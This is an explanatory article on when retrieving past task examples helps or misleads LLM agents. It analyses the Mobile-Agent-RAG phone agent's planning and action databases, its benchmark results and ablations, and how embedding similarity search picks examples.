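# When retrieving past task examples helps LLM agents and when it misleads them

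## What an agent already knows and what a database adds

An LLM agent is a large language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result. Some developers connect the agent to a database of past tasks, each stored with the steps that solved it. Before the agent plans or acts, a search program copies the entries most similar to the current task into the prompt as examples. How much these examples help depends on what the model could already do. An example that repeats what the model would have done anyway only makes the prompt longer, and one that fits the task badly can make the model fail where it would otherwise have succeeded.

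### One task, step by step

Suppose a user asks a phone agent to find a hotpot restaurant near a university campus and write its address and average rating in a notes app. *Mobile-Agent-RAG* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) records how a person does this: open Maps, tap the search bar, type the query, press enter, tap the first result, swipe down for the details, go back to the home screen, open Notes, tap "+", tap "text", and type the address and the rating.

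Their phone agent, which has one database for planning and another for actions, divides the same work between two model calls. The planner breaks the task into subtasks, such as finding the restaurant in Maps. The action selector uses the current screenshot to pick the next action, such as a tap at a particular point on the screen. After the phone carries out the action, another model call compares the screens before and after to check whether it worked, and the planner revises its plan. The loop runs until the agent marks the task complete or reaches its limit of 30 steps. Simpler agents use a single call for both planning and action selection.

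Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, write the loop in a general form. At step $t$ the agent has a history $h_t$, which consists of the task description and every observation and action so far. The model draws its next action from a probability distribution over possible actions:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that training fixes. The full record of one attempt, with its observations and actions in order, is a trajectory. Retrieval adds one item to the formula, a block $m_t$ of text from the database:

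$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid m_t, h_t)$$

The parameters are the same in both lines. Fine-tuning, the main alternative, is further training that changes $\theta$ itself.

### Where the parameters fall short

For the restaurant task, the model's parameters already contain most of the knowledge that matters. A current model can work out without a database that a map app has a search bar, that a listing shows an address, and that the search has to come before the note.

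Builders of these systems point to more local gaps in what an agent knows. An agent may not know the layout of a particular app, such as that the rating appears only after a swipe, or that "+" opens a menu instead of a blank page. It may also not know local conventions. Zhou and colleagues had to tell their agent that a new note needs no title unless the user asks for one. The gap is larger in professional work, where Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SkillsBench* that general models lack the procedural knowledge a specialist brings to the job. Agents also lack facts newer than their training data. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, observed that a model cannot easily expand or revise the knowledge in its parameters, whereas an engineer can replace an external text collection.

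An agent can close some of these gaps by checking its environment. If a restaurant opened last week, the agent can find it in the map app without a database. A database also becomes outdated. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, that outdated knowledge often fails without any sign because its wording still matches the task.

Zhou and colleagues attribute two kinds of failure to relying on the model's parameters alone. In "strategic hallucinations", the planner invents a route that the apps do not support. "Operational errors" are wrong low-level actions, such as tapping a button that merely resembles the right one. The diagnosis is plausible for plans but only partly right for taps, since some of these errors come from misreading the screen, and they report that their agent sometimes failed on unfamiliar layouts even after the search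 had returned a relevant example.

### From case-based reasoning to examples in the prompt

Solving a problem by looking up a similar one is a much older idea than language models. In AI, it goes back to Roger Schank's 1982 work on how people are reminded of earlier situations. The first such system, Janet Kolodner's CYRUS (1983), answered questions about the travels and meetings of US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994), the field's standard overview, first illustrates the idea with a physician who is reminded of a patient from two weeks before and reuses that diagnosis and treatment. Aamodt and Plaza add that the reminder should come from the symptoms and not, say, from hair color. Much of the later trouble with retrieval comes from matching on irrelevant features in this way.

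The *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (2025) lists four steps in case-based reasoning: retrieve a similar case, reuse its solution, revise that solution to fit the new circumstances, and retain the result for next time.

Language models made the middle two steps easier. Lewis and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation in 2020. Their system searched 21 million Wikipedia passages for those closest to a question, then gave them to a language model, which wrote the answer. It answered 44.5 percent of a standard set of factual questions correctly. The best model that relied on parameters alone scored 36.6 percent, although it had 11 billion parameters and the retrieval system's generator had 400 million. The retrieval system also used knowledge stored in its parameters, since it answered correctly 11.8 percent of the time when no retrieved passage contained the right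 answer.

Lewis and colleagues retrieved documents, whereas Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, retrieved solved cases. An in-context example is a solved case placed in the prompt for the model to follow, with no change to its parameters. If $C$ is a list of $k$ solved cases, each an input $x_i$ with its answer $y_i$, the model produces an answer $y$ to a new input $x$ with probability $p(y \mid C, x)$. Liu and colleagues noticed that the choice of cases mattered a good deal, as five random draws of examples for the same sentiment test gave accuracies between 86.9 and 95.8 percent. So they converted each text to an embedding, a list of numbers built so that similar texts get nearby lists, and took the $k$ cases nearest to the new input. This is called top-$k$ retrieval. On 100 factual questions, the model answered 46 percent correctly with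 the ten nearest examples and 31 percent with the ten farthest.

Work on LLM agents draws on both lines of research. *Memento* (2025) defines an LLM agent as a case-based reasoner, in which a policy picks a past case and a language model reuses and revises it. Ferraz and colleagues retrieve whole trajectories, while other systems store shorter entries, such as a task instruction with a list of steps or a lesson drawn from a failure. According to *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026), most agents still use past cases only as examples to read, and few extract lessons from them.

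### Rescued failures and broken successes

Measuring what a database adds requires running the same model on the same tasks with and without it. Comparing two different agents doesn't isolate the database's effect, because their models, prompts and tools also differ. For this reason, Ferraz and colleagues, who collected published results for one model on one benchmark, warn readers to treat the comparison as qualitative.

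Each task in such a paired test has one of four outcomes. The agent may succeed both times or fail both times, and those tasks cancel out. What remains is the failures that retrieval rescues and the successes that it breaks:

$$\text{net gain} = \frac{\text{failures rescued} - \text{successes broken}}{\text{number of tasks}}$$

In a hypothetical case, an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks without retrieval. With retrieval, it completes 12 of the 40 tasks it had failed but fails 5 of the 60 it had completed, so its success rate rises from 60 to 67 percent. If retrieval caused more new failures than new successes, the success rate would fall, which researchers call negative transfer.

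The same 7-point gain in success rate could come from 7 rescues and no breakages or from 40 rescues and 33 breakages, and few people would deploy those two databases the same way. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026), which trains retrieved knowledge into a small added memory for question answering, measures breakages and reports that its memory spoils 21 percent fewer of the model's correct answers than a memory trained to imitate a retriever. In agents, one likely source of breakages is experience following, the tendency to reproduce the retrieved solution when the retrieved task resembles the current one. Luo and colleagues note that past successes can influence an agent so strongly that a small change in circumstances is enough to cause an error.

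The formula also shows why a good model has less to gain. Let $s$ be the success rate without retrieval, $r$ the share of failures that retrieval rescues and $b$ the share of successes that it breaks. Then

$$\text{net gain} = (1-s)\,r - s\,b$$

In the invented case, $r$ is 30 percent and $b$ is about 8 percent. If a stronger model uses the same database with $r$ and $b$ unchanged, the gain shrinks as $s$ rises. It reaches zero when $s = r/(r+b)$, here about 78 percent, and above that the database does harm. Real values of $r$ and $b$ will differ between models, so this is a reason to measure them rather than a prediction.

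Chance also makes results harder to interpret, because the same model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next even without a database. In the invented case, 17 tasks changed outcome. A fair coin tossed 17 times splits 12 to 5 or more unevenly about 14 percent of the time, so a seven-point difference on 100 tasks is weak evidence. Ferraz and colleagues apply a test of this kind, McNemar's test, to their own results. In one comparison, retrieval raised a fine-tuned model from 15.6 to 28.1 percent on 64 science tasks, but even that gain fell short of the usual 5 percent significance threshold. Li and colleagues run every task three times in each condition.

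The run with retrieval should also resemble real use. Skills are files of written instructions for one kind of task. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that nearly all the evidence on them comes from tests in which someone has already picked the right file and the agent has no memory of earlier work. Its design adds a condition in which the agent must choose from whatever library is installed.

### Three recurring test environments

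Researchers use the same few environments repeatedly. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns a simulator of household chores into a text game in which the agent reads a description of a room and types commands. There are six types of task: put an object somewhere, put two objects somewhere, examine an object under a lamp, and clean, heat or cool an object before putting it away. The "unseen" test set has 134 tasks in new rooms but of the same six types, so "unseen" here doesn't mean that the kind of task is absent from the database or the training data.

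*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) is a text game with ten locations where the agent carries out elementary-school science experiments, such as wiring a metal fork into a circuit to see whether a bulb lights up. It has 30 tasks on 10 topics, and each task has many variations. The game awards partial credit for intermediate steps, though some later studies convert the scores to plain success or failure. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) finds that ScienceWorld requires more common-sense reasoning than ALFWorld, but that its objects are easier to locate.

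SkillsBench, by Li and colleagues, has 87 professional tasks in 8 domains, from finance to cybersecurity. A human specialist would need more than four hours for each of 28 of these tasks. Each task comes with a folder of expert-written skills, and the two main conditions differ only in whether the agent has that folder. A fixed program decides whether the result passes. Earlier versions had 85 or 86 tasks, and *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) cautions that scores on them are not directly comparable.

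### What an example can supply

A retrieved example can help in three ways. It can supply knowledge the model lacks, such as where an app keeps a setting. It can supply a strategy the model could have found itself with more attempts or thought. Or it can show the expected format of actions. ALFWorld's format is strict. The prompt in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) lists ten command forms and requires the reply to follow the word "Action:". When a command fails, the game returns only "Nothing happens", with no hint of what was wrong.

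The value of a gain from retrieval depends on whether the examples supply knowledge, strategy or format. An agent that lacks knowledge has to get it from a source such as a database, a search or more training. A stronger model may need no help with strategy, and a few lines of instructions can often specify the format.

Existing results separate the three only roughly. On factual questions, retrieval helps mostly by supplying knowledge. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) found that retrieved text significantly improved the smaller models, whose parameters hold less knowledge. In the sentiment test of Liu and colleagues, a program that copied the majority label of the nearest examples was right 50.2 percent of the time, about chance, so their labels alone were almost no help. GPT-3 reached 92 percent with the same kind of retrieved examples and 88 percent with random ones. The model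 could already tell praise from complaint, and the examples mainly showed it what to do and which labels to use. In their test on factual questions, the farthest examples showed the question-and-answer format as well as the nearest did, so format cannot explain the 15-point gap between them.

The best evidence for agents comes from Ferraz and colleagues, who tested Ministral 3-8B, a small open model, with its parameters frozen. It completed 4.5 percent of ALFWorld tasks without retrieval and 64.2 percent with four retrieved trajectories in the prompt. The model very likely already knew that a microwave heats food. Its prompt listed the valid command forms in both conditions, though a list may teach the format less well than a worked example does. Ferraz and colleagues say the trajectories guided the model on formatting, breaking a task into subgoals, and parts of the strategy.

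Ferraz and colleagues also divided the task types into an easier and a harder group and retrieved a single trajectory from one group or the other. On the harder tasks, the model succeeded 0 percent of the time without retrieval, 5.5 percent with a trajectory from the easier group, and 33.9 percent with one from the harder group. Both kinds of trajectory show the format of commands, so seeing the format alone prevented few of these failures, and the model needed to see the right sequence of steps. On the easier tasks, the source of the trajectory mattered much less. Success rose from 8.2 percent without retrieval to 35.6 percent with a trajectory from the harder group and 42.9 percent with one from the easier group. They suggest this is because the harder tasks often contain the easier ones as parts.

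## A phone agent with one database for planning and another for actions

In a text game such as ALFWorld, one stored trajectory shows an agent both the order of the steps and the wording of each command. On a phone these are separate problems, because a plan such as "find the restaurant, then write the note" works on any phone, whereas the position of the search button depends on the app, the screen size and the latest update. Zhou and colleagues therefore gave their phone agent, Mobile-Agent-RAG, one database that only the planner reads and another that only the action selector reads. They released the work in November 2025, and it appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026.

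### Why planning and acting might need different knowledge

The split between planning and choosing actions comes from an earlier agent, which Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mobile-Agent-E*. They argued that in previous phone agents the planning call mostly tracked progress, so the call that chose the taps also had to work out the strategy. In their design, the planner receives the task, the screenshot and the progress so far, but not the detailed list of texts and icons on the screen, which they thought would add noise to planning. The action selector gets that list, with coordinates for every item, because it has to produce the tap.

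Zhou and colleagues argue that in this design the planner lacks strategies that have worked before, and the action selector lacks facts about a particular app's interface. The planner searches its database using the whole task, which the agent knows from the start, while the action selector searches using the current subtask, which the planner has to write first. A search for "tap the search icon" could return nearly identical entries for Maps, YouTube or X, even though the button is in a different place in each app. The agent therefore keeps a separate library of actions for each app and searches only the one for the app it is using.

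Using two databases is sensible engineering, but the experiments don't really test the claim that the two kinds of knowledge must differ. Zhou and colleagues didn't swap the databases or give both calls the same whole trajectories, either of which would have tested it. They also make the planner's entries sound more abstract than they are.

### The planner's database

Each entry pairs a task instruction with the steps a person took to complete it. One instruction asks for the best ramen place in the Chicago Loop with at least 500 reviews and a rating above 4.5, and for a summary of its reviews in the notes app. Zhou and colleagues store it with these steps, paraphrased here: open Maps, tap the search bar, type a query for the best ramen place in the Loop, press enter, scroll for more results, tap a particular ramen bar, scroll through its reviews, go to the home screen, open Notes, tap "+",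 tap "text", and type the summary.

That is a list of taps with the coordinates removed, and it reads much like the hotpot entry described earlier. It is useful for planning mainly because it covers the whole task across both apps, while an action entry covers a single tap.

To collect these entries, several people carried out the tasks on real phones while software logged the screens, the times and every action. Zhou and colleagues threw out failed and incomplete attempts, removed near-duplicates, and kept the shortest sequence that reliably completed each task. They wrote these sequences up as concise steps with uniform terminology.

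Keeping the shortest run removes detours, but it also removes evidence of how the person made choices. The ramen task sets a minimum number of reviews and a minimum rating, but no step in the stored entry checks either. The person presumably read both on the screen, which required no tap that could be recorded. In the hotpot entry, the person taps the first result. An agent that closely imitates such entries could learn to tap a restaurant without checking whether it meets the requirements. Zhou and colleagues don't examine whether their agent does this.

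They also give two sizes for this database, 25 entries in the appendix on the search algorithm and 50 in the appendix on cost. The smaller number fits the rest of the description, since they recorded 25 tasks and kept one sequence for each. The larger number equals the whole benchmark, including the 25 tasks they used for testing. The discrepancy matters because if the database really held all 50, the agent would have had the answer to every test task, and the results below would mean very little. A mistake in the appendix is much more likely.

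### The action database

Each entry in the action database contains a written subtask, a screenshot of the phone at that moment, and the correct action. One entry for X, the social network, pairs the subtask "Tap the search icon" with a screenshot and a tap at the point x = 313, y = 2636.

People did less of this work because the agent itself ran the 25 tasks while software logged each subtask, screenshot and action. A person stepped in only when the agent went wrong. Annotators then corrected or discarded bad entries and removed duplicates, which left 167 entries across eight apps. The largest libraries are Maps, with 28 entries, and Tripadvisor, with 27. Notes has the fewest, with 5, even though every task ends in that app, because writing a note takes the same few taps each time.

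The search chooses an entry by comparing only the wording of the subtask, then returns that entry with its screenshot. If the planner used the same words for a search icon on the app's home page and one on a page further in, the search would return the same example for both.

Stored coordinates are the other weak point, because they hold only for the same screen size and app layout. The phone agent has some protection, since its action selector also receives the current positions of everything on the screen and can correct an outdated example. *UI-Mate* (2026), which covers agents for desktop computers, instead gives the agent a short summary of the finished, current and upcoming subtasks before each model call. The summary omits pixel positions and individual actions, so the agent has to find its target on the live screen and can cope when the interface changes. However, the summary can't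 help an agent that understands the subtask but doesn't recognize the button.

### What the curation cost

Zhou and colleagues estimate that building both databases took about 5 hours and cost $74.25, or roughly 12 minutes and $2.97 for each of the 25 tasks. They ran the work on a single consumer graphics card, since most of the time was spent waiting for the model's replies.

Those figures appear to leave out the work of the people who performed the tasks by hand, compared the attempts, picked the shortest and checked the agent's logged actions. One pass through the agent's loop takes 38.71 seconds on average, and the agent needed 18.8 steps per task in the tests. Multiplying the two gives 12.13 minutes, exactly the reported construction time per task. The 5 hours are therefore the time the agent needs to run each task once. The $74.25 is a charge for tokens, the units of text that model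 providers bill for, at 188,526 tokens per task. The human hours are probably the larger expense, but Zhou and colleagues don't report them.

Collecting demonstrations for *K^2-Agent* (2026), another phone agent, took manual work at every step. A human operator recorded them for AndroidWorld, a benchmark with 116 categories of phone task. Before each action, the operator stated the intention, such as swiping up to find the audio recorder, and the system saved the exact action with screenshots from before and after. This produced 103 demonstrations for the 116 categories, because some categories could share a demonstration and others were too hard for a human expert to complete reliably. A database of human solutions therefore lacks examples of tasks that people can't reliably complete, which may be where an agent most needs help.

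A model can do part of the writing. UI-Mate uses a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, to annotate each recording with the state of the screen, the intent, the action and how to locate the target visually. The model also splits the recording into subtasks, each with a condition that shows when it is complete.

The databases also need upkeep, which Zhou and colleagues don't estimate. When an app changes its layout, its 20 or so action entries may all need recording again. The planner's entries should last longer, because "open Notes, tap '+'" still applies if the "+" moves.

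### One task through the loop

Zhou and colleagues show a run on a test task in which the agent must search X for discussions of 2025 metaverse chat tools and summarize three of them in Notes.

The agent first converts the instruction to an embedding with Contriever, a text-search model from 2022. It then retrieves the three stored instructions whose embeddings are closest by cosine similarity. One stored task closely resembles this one. It asks for three fun or useful mobile apps trending on X, with a summary of their features in Notes. Its steps are to open X, tap the search bar, type the query, press enter, scroll through posts three times, go home, open Notes, tap "+", tap "text" and type the summary.

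The planner reads the three examples together with the instruction and a screenshot of the phone. Its plan for the metaverse task has nine points, which match the steps of the stored X task almost line for line, with the new query in place of the old one. The planner sees examples only at this first step. After that, it revises the plan using the previous version, the progress so far and the notes. It doesn't search for new examples, even if the task goes in a direction that the first three don't cover.

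The action selector, by contrast, looks up one example for every action. This helps with the plan's second point, "tap on the search bar", which takes two taps in X, one on an icon near the bottom of the screen and one on the text field that then appears at the top. The planner's examples leave out the first tap, but the X library contains it as the entry quoted above.

In the illustrated run, the agent taps at x = 313, y = 2636, the same pixel as in the stored entry. It may have copied the coordinates, but the same agent produced the stored entry, probably on the same phone, so it could also have worked them out again from the screen. The difference would matter on another phone, where copied coordinates could be wrong.

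The call that checks each action classifies the outcome as successful, leading to the wrong page, or changing nothing. Failures go into an error log that the action selector reads before its next attempt. After several failures in a row, the planner also gets the log and reconsiders the approach. In the original framework by Wang and colleagues, this happened after two consecutive failures.

Another call takes notes, which in this task are the names of the tools and what people write about them. The summary depends on these notes because the posts are no longer on the screen when the agent types in the other app. The illustrated run takes eleven actions. The agent didn't follow the stored example blindly, since it scrolls through the posts once and the example scrolled three times. However, one scroll gives it little evidence for deciding which three tools people are discussing.

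### Results on 25 tasks

Zhou and colleagues built their own benchmark, Mobile-Eval-RAG, because they found existing ones unsuited to testing retrieval. It has 50 tasks, ten in each of five categories: information searching, trending topics, restaurants, online shopping and travel planning. A language model drafted the tasks and people checked that they were feasible. Each task spans two or three apps and takes 16.9 steps on average. They used the first five tasks in each category to build the databases and the other five as the test set.

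The main comparison is with Mobile-Agent-E, the same framework without retrieval. Both agents had the same actions and starting tips, such as closing pop-ups when an app opens. A third version, from Wang and colleagues, writes its own tips and shortcuts after each task. The agents ran on real phones, and human annotators scored them as they worked. Completion rate is the share of a task's checklist that the agent fulfilled. All figures are percentages.

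| Model | Success, no retrieval | Success, self-written tips | Success, two databases | Completion, no retrieval | Completion, self-written tips | Completion, two databases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48 | 56 | 76 | 58.3 | 61.2 | 75.7 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 76 | 84 | 67.0 | 73.3 | 79.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 72 | 84 | 72.3 | 76.7 | 79.6 |

The test set has 25 tasks, so each task is worth 4 percentage points. The agent went from 12 successes to 19 on Gemini, and from 15 to 21 on each of the other two models. Six of the seven added successes on Gemini came from the harder categories (restaurants, shopping and travel), where the agent rose from 4 out of 15 to 10. On the simpler categories it went from 8 out of 10 to 9.

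The action selector also made fewer mistakes. The share of its actions that worked and moved the task forward rose from 74.1 to 90.1 percent with Gemini, but only from 91.0 to 92.7 percent with Claude, which was already accurate. Claude's success rate still rose by 24 points, so more accurate actions can't account for much of its gain.

In their abstract, Zhou and colleagues report an 11.0 percent improvement in completion rate. This matches the relative gain over the version with self-written tips, from 70.4 to 78.1 percent averaged over the three models, which is a gain of 7.7 percentage points. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the databases drew on 25 extra tasks and on human correction, while the self-writing version seems to have learned only from the test tasks as it went through them. The result doesn't show that human examples are better than an agent's own notes when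 both draw on the same experience.

The test set has only 25 tasks, which limits what the success rates can show. Every rate is a multiple of 4 percent, which is consistent with a single run of each task. Zhou and colleagues don't publish results task by task, so the number of tasks that succeeded without retrieval but failed with it is unknown. On Gemini, retrieval produced a net gain of seven tasks. If it fixed seven and broke none, a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 1.6 percent of the time. The figure is 3.9 percent if it fixed eight and broke one, and 6.5 percent, above the usual 5 percent threshold, if it fixed nine and broke two. On GPT-4o and Claude, the net gain was six, and a single broken task would put the figure above 5 percent. The gain appears on all three models, which makes pure luck unlikely, though the three comparisons share the same 25 tasks.

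### What counts as a success

In this study, a run counts as a success if the agent completes the task within 30 steps, doesn't mistakenly judge the task complete, and never repeats one action more than five times in a row. These conditions are mostly about how a run ends, so a success doesn't mean that the agent did everything the user asked. The conditions resemble termination error, a measure in Mobile-Agent-E that flags every run that stops for any reason other than the agent's own decision. Zhou and colleagues also require that decision to be correct.

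The paper's results show that some runs counted as "correct" with part of the task undone. Each task has a checklist of 8 items if it uses two apps and 10 if it uses three. If every successful run had fulfilled its whole checklist, the completion rate, which is the share of items fulfilled, could not be lower than the success rate. With GPT-4o, the success rate is 84 percent and the completion rate is 79.1 percent. With Gemini on the simpler tasks, they are 90 and 78 percent. Even if the one failed task there had scored zero, the nine successful ones would have fulfilled less than 87 percent of their items on average. The agent without retrieval shows the same gap, with a success rate of 80 percent and a completion rate of 63.4 percent on the same tasks.

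The completion rate is the more informative measure, and retrieval raises it by 17.4 points on Gemini, 12.1 on GPT-4o and 7.3 on Claude. It also has a weakness, because all checklist items carry equal weight, and in a typical two-app task three of the eight items are opening the first app, opening Notes and creating a note. A language model drafted the checklists and people refined them. Annotators applied them while watching the runs live, and Zhou and colleagues don't mention hiding from them which agent was running.

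One secondary measure, step efficiency (the completion rate divided by the number of steps), contains an error. Zhou and colleagues report 4.30 with retrieval on the harder tasks, but their completion rate of 74.2 percent and 21.6 steps give 3.44. That is still well above the 2.31 without retrieval, so the error doesn't change the conclusion.

### Which database does the work

To measure each database's effect, Zhou and colleagues ran the agent with one or both removed. They show most of these results in charts without exact success rates, but they publish the percentage of each version's failures that fell into each of three types. Only certain whole numbers of failures fit those percentages, which imply 13 failures out of 25 with neither database, 11 with only the planning database, 8 with only the action database, and 6 with both.

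| Databases in use | Successes out of 25 (inferred) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 12 |
| Planner's only | 14 |
| Action selector's only | 17 |
| Both | 19 |

The action database alone adds five successful tasks, the planner's database alone adds two, and together they add seven. The planner's database therefore adds two tasks whether or not the action database is present. Zhou and colleagues call the two databases complementary and write that good plans help only when execution is accurate, but if that effect were strong, the planner's database should add more when the action database is present. A difference of two tasks could also be chance, so the success counts are weak evidence that this agent needs the planner's database. Zhou and colleagues do find that removing it lowers the highest completion rate the agent reaches.

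*LEGOMem* (2025) made a similar comparison and found the reverse. In its workflow automation system, an orchestrator plans and delegates work to task agents, which carry it out. Giving memory to both worked best, but the orchestrator's memory mattered more. Performance dropped noticeably when only the task agents had memory, though it was still better than with no memory.

The two results may both be right. LEGOMem's task agents call software tools and don't have to find small icons on a screen, so the hard part is deciding which agent does what. For phone agents in 2024, finding the right button was a large part of the task, especially for Gemini. If this explains the difference, the more valuable database is the one that helps with whichever the agent does worse, planning or acting, and that can change with the model. LEGOMem's orchestrator also received complete past solutions, which fits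 poorly with the idea that planners need only high-level knowledge.

Two calls that involve no retrieval, one that takes notes and one that checks each action, mattered more than the two databases combined. The full agent's success rate was 76 percent. It fell to 48 percent without the databases, 20 percent without the note-taking call, and 24 percent without the action-checking call. An agent that loses track of what it has read, or doesn't notice that a tap failed, gets little benefit from a good example.

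### How close the test tasks are to the stored ones

Zhou and colleagues describe their results as evidence that the agent handles previously unseen tasks. The test tasks were new, but they were the same kinds of tasks as the stored ones. The stored shopping tasks involve a tablet, a portable speaker, a desk lamp, dog supplies and a laptop. The shopping tasks in the test set involve an ergonomic chair, a blender, a mechanical keyboard, a monitor and a printer, on the same Walmart app and mostly within a similar budget. Similarly, one stored task is a request for recent space discoveries, and one test task is a request for the next three space missions. Each of the eight apps in the study has its own action library.

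This closeness is deliberate. Zhou and colleagues rejected the benchmark of Wang and colleagues partly because its tasks were too different from one another for testing retrieval. In their own benchmark, tasks in a category share apps and patterns of interaction but differ in content. They argue that this variation rules out memorization. It does rule out copying a stored run word for word, since a query for a blender won't find a keyboard, but it doesn't test whether the databases help with an app that nobody recorded or a new kind of task. The results show what retrieval can do when somebody has already solved five tasks of the same kind in the same apps. This is realistic for a company that automates a fixed set of routines, but less so for a general assistant.

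Performance also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On *MemGUI-Bench* (2026), which tests how well phone agents remember information, Mobile-Agent-E completed 5.5 percent of tasks on the first attempt and 10.2 percent with three attempts, even with its long-term memory switched on.

All three models date from 2024, and Zhou and colleagues find that the stronger ones benefit less. They don't test a model that can already use the eight apps well.

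They report two kinds of remaining failure. Some occur when the databases have no good match for the task or the screen, and they suggest having the system look for these gaps and request new entries. The others are the failures on unfamiliar layouts mentioned earlier. They have no category for runs that went wrong because of an example, which would take a task-by-task comparison to find.

### What a different choice of examples would have done

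None of the experiments gave the agent randomly chosen examples, and none put the planner's whole database into the prompt. Either control would have shown whether the similarity search helps.

Choosing examples by similarity may not help much here. All 50 tasks end with a note in the same app, so every entry in the planner's database, however poor the match, shows the final steps of the test task. An agent that has seen any example could complete the checklist items for opening Notes and creating a note. The other steps vary little within a category. The database has 25 entries, five per category, so three drawn at random would include at least one from the right category about half the time.

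The planning database is also small enough for the agent to use without a search. Its 25 entries, each with about a dozen short steps, come to a few thousand tokens, and the agent already uses about 7,000 on each pass through its loop. The planner needs examples only once per task, so including all of them would add little to the cost. Including the whole action database would be harder because its entries contain screenshots. Filtering by app probably narrows the choices considerably before the agent compares entries for similarity, since no app has more than 28.

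A third control would replace the examples with a short written guide to the eight apps, with instructions such as "in X, tap the icon at the bottom first, then the field at the top". If the guide worked as well as the databases, the agent would have lacked a few facts about the interfaces, which a person could quickly write down. If the retrieved examples beat both the guide and randomly drawn examples, that would be good evidence for matching each task with its nearest neighbors. The study supports the claim that human-checked examples from the same apps helped three 2024 models, but it doesn't show how much the choice of examples mattered.

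## How similar examples are found and what similarity misses

The similarity search that chooses an agent's examples takes only a few lines of code, and agents for phones, websites and household robots all use some version of it. But a high similarity score can come from an irrelevant part of the sentence.

### From an instruction to a ranked list

The first step below happens once, when a developer builds the database. The others happen for every new task.

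1. An embedding model converts each stored instruction to a list of numbers $d_i$, which the database keeps next to the entry.
2. When a new task arrives, the same model converts its instruction to a list $q$.
3. A program computes the similarity between $q$ and each $d_i$.
4. The program sorts the entries from most to least similar.
5. It copies the first $k$ entries into the prompt.

The usual measure is cosine similarity. If one draws each list as an arrow, it is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

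$$\cos(q,d_i)=\frac{\sum_j q_j\,d_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_j q_j^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j d_{ij}^2}}$$

Vectors that point the same way have a cosine similarity of 1, and vectors at right angles have a similarity of 0. Some systems rank by straight-line distance instead. If all the vectors have length 1, the squared distance between the query $q$ and an entry $d_i$ is $2-2\cos(q,d_i)$, so the two measures rank the entries in the same order.

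Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a person usually can't say what any one of them stands for. Suppose instead that an embedding has only two numbers, one for the object and one for the procedure. The new task is "put a clean mug on the shelf", and the database has two entries.

| Text | Object | Procedure | Cosine with the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task: put a clean mug on the shelf | 0.8 | 0.6 | |
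| Stored: put a mug on the shelf | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Stored: put a clean plate in the cabinet | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

All three arrows have length 1, so each cosine is the sum of the products, such as 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8. The mug entry ranks first, although it has the wrong procedure. An agent that imitates it would put a dirty mug on the shelf, because only the plate entry includes washing in the sink. With $k=2$, both entries would reach the prompt. But a real database might have dozens of mug entries, which would fill the top places ahead of any plate entry.

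The result depends on how heavily the embedding weights each feature. If the model multiplied the procedure number by a factor $w$, the new task would become $(0.8,\ 0.6w)$, and the plate entry would rank first once $w$ exceeded 4/3. Training sets these weights, and a developer who uses an existing embedding model can't easily see or adjust them. The developer can choose which text to embed, and the early systems differ mainly in that choice.

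### Choosing what to compare

RCI, an earlier agent that prompted a language model to operate web pages, relied on a fixed list, written by its developers, of which examples went with each task. *Synapse* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the list with a search. On MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks such as entering a date or sorting email, its agent embeds the task description together with the starting state of the page, finds the three nearest stored entries, and picks the task that most of them belong to. If two belong to "enter-date" and one to "click-button", the agent reads all the stored examples for "enter-date".

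With demonstrations from 48 tasks, the agent averaged a 99.2 percent success rate across 64 tasks, and it did almost as well on the 16 tasks without demonstrations as on the rest. Many of those 16 closely resembled stored tasks, such as another version of the same email page. A mismatched example caused failures on only one task, in 2 percent of its runs. The vote guards against a single wrong match, but it works only because MiniWoB++ sorts its tasks into named families, and an open-ended collection of user requests has no such labels.

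*Open-Ended Instructable Embodied Agents with Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (Sarch, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes HELPER, a simulated household robot that turns a conversation with its user into a short Python program. Each entry in its memory pairs a piece of language with the program that carried it out. HELPER compares the new conversation only with the stored language, by straight-line distance between embeddings, and puts the three nearest pairs in the prompt.

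Matching on wording suits personal routines. A user can tell HELPER once that "the Mary cleaning" means washing two plates and two cups in the sink. HELPER can later find the stored program from that phrase alone, even though the phrase doesn't describe the procedure. In a test with 40 requests for stored routines, most of them with one to three changes, HELPER wrote the correct plan for 37.

HELPER also runs a different search when a step fails. A vision-language model compares the robot's view with a fixed list of failure descriptions, such as something blocking the object, and picks the best fit. HELPER then searches for stored corrections using both the conversation and the failure description, so a robot that can't reach a mug gets examples that resemble its problem as well as its instruction.

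Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *P-RAG*, added the agent's surroundings. Their agent plans chores in simulated homes and describes each view as a scene graph, a list of the visible objects and relations between them such as "on top of". An entry's score has two parts:

$$s=\mathrm{sim}(\text{new goal},\text{stored goal})+\max_t\ \mathrm{sim}(\text{current scene},\text{stored scene at step }t)$$

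Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity. The second part takes the best match between what the agent sees now and anything it saw during the stored run. If an agent that must water plants is standing at a sink, a stored run that passed a similar sink gets a higher score even if its goal was washing dishes. The entries come from the agent's own earlier attempts, including failed ones, and each has a flag for whether it completed the task.

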